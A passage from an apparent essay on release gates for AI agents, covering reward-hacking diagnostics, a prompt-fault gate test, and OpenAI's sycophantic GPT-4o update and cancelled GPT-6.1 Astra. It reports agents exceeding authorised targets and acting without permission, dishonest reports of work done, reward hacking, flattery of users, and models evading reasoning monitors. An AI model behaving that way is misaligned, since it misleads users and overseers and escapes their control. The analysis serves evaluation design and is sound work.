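| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Withdrawn candidate, graded truth unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Three certified hacking policies | 0.00 | 0.15–0.16 |

The ESS collapsed for every certified hacking policy, but it also fell below the threshold for the best player in the experiment, whose graded truth was 0.527. The policy that was simply bad stayed above the threshold. A low ESS therefore shows that a policy has changed a lot, whether it has improved or got worse.

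The last column looks more promising, and Roussel presents it as a possible way to decide which candidates to test first. But the withdrawn candidate weakens the pattern. It solved about 77% of its games with no measurable loss of graded truth, yet its share of unlikely words was well above that of the harmless policies.

In a stricter test, Roussel compared the hacking policy that raised the solve rate with a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance. None of six diagnostics met the preset criterion for responding more to hacking than to distance from the old policy. These results come from one seed, one small model and games of at most six turns, and they don't justify skipping a run of the candidate on fresh tasks.

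### Faults planted in prompts

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a release gate by deliberately corrupting GPT-4.1's instructions. The model had to send support tickets to the right department without breaking rules such as a ban on asking for passwords. One variant of the instructions biased the routing, and another removed key safety constraints. The test used prompt changes and no reinforcement learning, so it shows how a gate responds to a fault but not how training produces one.

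| Tickets | Prompt | Correct routing | Rule check passed | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Baseline | 28.3% | 96.7% | – |
| Customer support | Biased | 35.0% | 88.3% | Fail |
| Customer support | Constraints removed | 35.0% | 0% | Fail |
| IT service | Baseline | 38.3% | 93.3% | – |
| IT service | Biased | 37.3% | 91.5% | Fail |
| IT service | Constraints removed | 40.0% | 0% | Fail |

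The gate rejected all four variants. A gate that required only an increase in measured routing accuracy would have accepted three of them, including the two that failed every rule check.

That contrast makes the case for guardrails look stronger than it is. Each test used about 60 tickets, so the rise from 28.3% to 35.0% is four tickets. A success test with a confidence bound would have accepted none of the variants. Maiorano's stricter success measure, which requires the model to follow the rules, fell to zero whenever the constraints were missing. A drop from nearly all to none is also easy to detect.

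The gate rejected the biased prompt for IT tickets, although its scores were worse by only one or two tickets in 60. Thresholds that tight would often reject an unchanged prompt on a second run. Maiorano reports no test of how often the gate wrongly rejects a good prompt, and a gate that rejected every prompt would have had the same perfect record on these four.

None of the studies cited here runs the same reinforcement-learning candidates through both a success-only gate and a multi-metric gate and counts each gate's mistakes. Such a study would need perhaps a hundred candidates, some with real gains and some with exploits that arose in training, and people would have to judge each one without seeing either gate's decision. The results could then show how many bad candidates the guardrails stopped and how many good ones they rejected.

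### Two release decisions at OpenAI

Release decisions offer weaker evidence, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different rule. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the favourable results and began reversing it three days after the rollout finished.

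The four guardrails would probably not have helped. Flattery in a conversation involves no broken tool calls, loops or timeouts. Verifier disagreement might have risen, but only if the reference used different evidence from the reward. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and the trial with users also relied partly on such ratings. The experts used different evidence, and they did disagree. OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative.

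The company also found that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, so a gate has to test the exact combination of changes that will be deployed.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided the other way and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Ray (2026) quotes its explanation in the title of *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

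This closely follows the gate's logic. Ability rose, but the company still held the model back because other behaviour had worsened. Acting without permission also resembles the forbidden calls that the gate counts. OpenAI described one test of this behaviour when it launched GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The 0% result is more reassuring if it comes from many trials. If there were 100 trials, the true rate could still be about 3%.

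None of the four guardrails measures dishonest reports. If an agent says it ran the tests but the log contains no such call, every action may still be valid and both verifiers may pass the code. A team could count these cases by comparing the agent's final message with the harness's log. That count would be a sensible fifth guardrail for agents whose users rely on their reports.

The GPT-6.1 decision shows that a leading developer will give up a more capable model because it behaves worse. The public never used the model, so this case can't show whether the decision was correct. The published accounts give no margins or sample sizes, and neither case provides evidence on whether limits on loops or timeouts are useful.

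### Objections

Guardrails may penalize exploration. The OpenThoughts agent made more tool errors while solving far more tasks, so a tight limit on those errors would have rejected it. The best Wordle player also set off Roussel's alarm, but that alarm measured difference from the old policy, which the gate shouldn't limit. Setting separate margins for harmless failed commands and forbidden calls addresses much of the remaining problem. Some false rejections will remain, but a team can reduce them by testing its margins on past releases it knows were good.

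The number of episodes required is a more serious difficulty for small teams. The loop test in the earlier sample-size calculation needed 6,155 episodes per checkpoint for 98% power, or 12,310 for the pair. That is half as many as the OpenThoughts run used for training, which was about 24,600 episodes (48 steps of 512 attempts).

Most of that expense comes from running the episodes. Counting invalid actions, loops and timeouts then takes little extra work because the log already contains them. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly describes using rolling windows and percentiles to keep monitoring overhead low during training. Using the reference verifier and human reviewers requires more resources, but they can check a sample of episodes.

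A third complaint, that the margins are matters of taste, is at least partly right, but it also applies to the alternatives. Maiorano's harness combines its measures with weights that depend on whether a company cares most about cost, risk or speed. One of three alternative weightings changed the top-ranked run in all six comparisons on document search. A success-only gate also reflects a choice, which is to allow any increase in the other measures.

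Putting a price on each outcome can narrow the disagreement. Suppose a solved task is worth $20 and a loop wastes $2 of computing. Over 100 episodes, a 4-point gain in success brings in $80 and a 2-point rise in loops costs $4, so a 2-point margin is easy to defend. If an unauthorised payment costs $5,000, a 2-point rise in such payments costs $10,000 over the same 100 episodes, and no plausible gain in success makes up for it. People will still have to argue about harms that have no agreed price.

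It also matters who chooses the margins. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision but says a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company that sets its margins in private can also change them without outsiders knowing. If it published them before the test, outsiders could see whether it kept to them, although the company would still have chosen them.

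The objection that I'd expect to last longest is false assurance: five passing results look like proof that an agent is sound.

The GPT-4o update shows how that can mislead even a company with many tests. Better monitors don't solve the problem either. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were told to try.

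Averages can also hide failures. In Microsoft's small-scale reproduction, overall loss, reward, entropy and drift stayed stable while extreme shifts in the policy's word probabilities grew in the text that followed tool calls. That study concerned unstable training, but a gate that checks only overall rates can miss problems in the same way. If a tenth of tasks use a particular tool and the loop rate on those tasks jumps from 10% to 25%, the overall rate rises by only 1.5 points, which is within a 2-point margin. Separate results for each major tool and type of task would reveal the jump, provided each group has enough episodes.

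A team can also limit how widely it releases a candidate that passes the gate. It can start with a small share of users, let expert testers block a wider release, and keep the previous model ready to restore. After a GPT-4o update had reached users, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to fully restore the earlier version.
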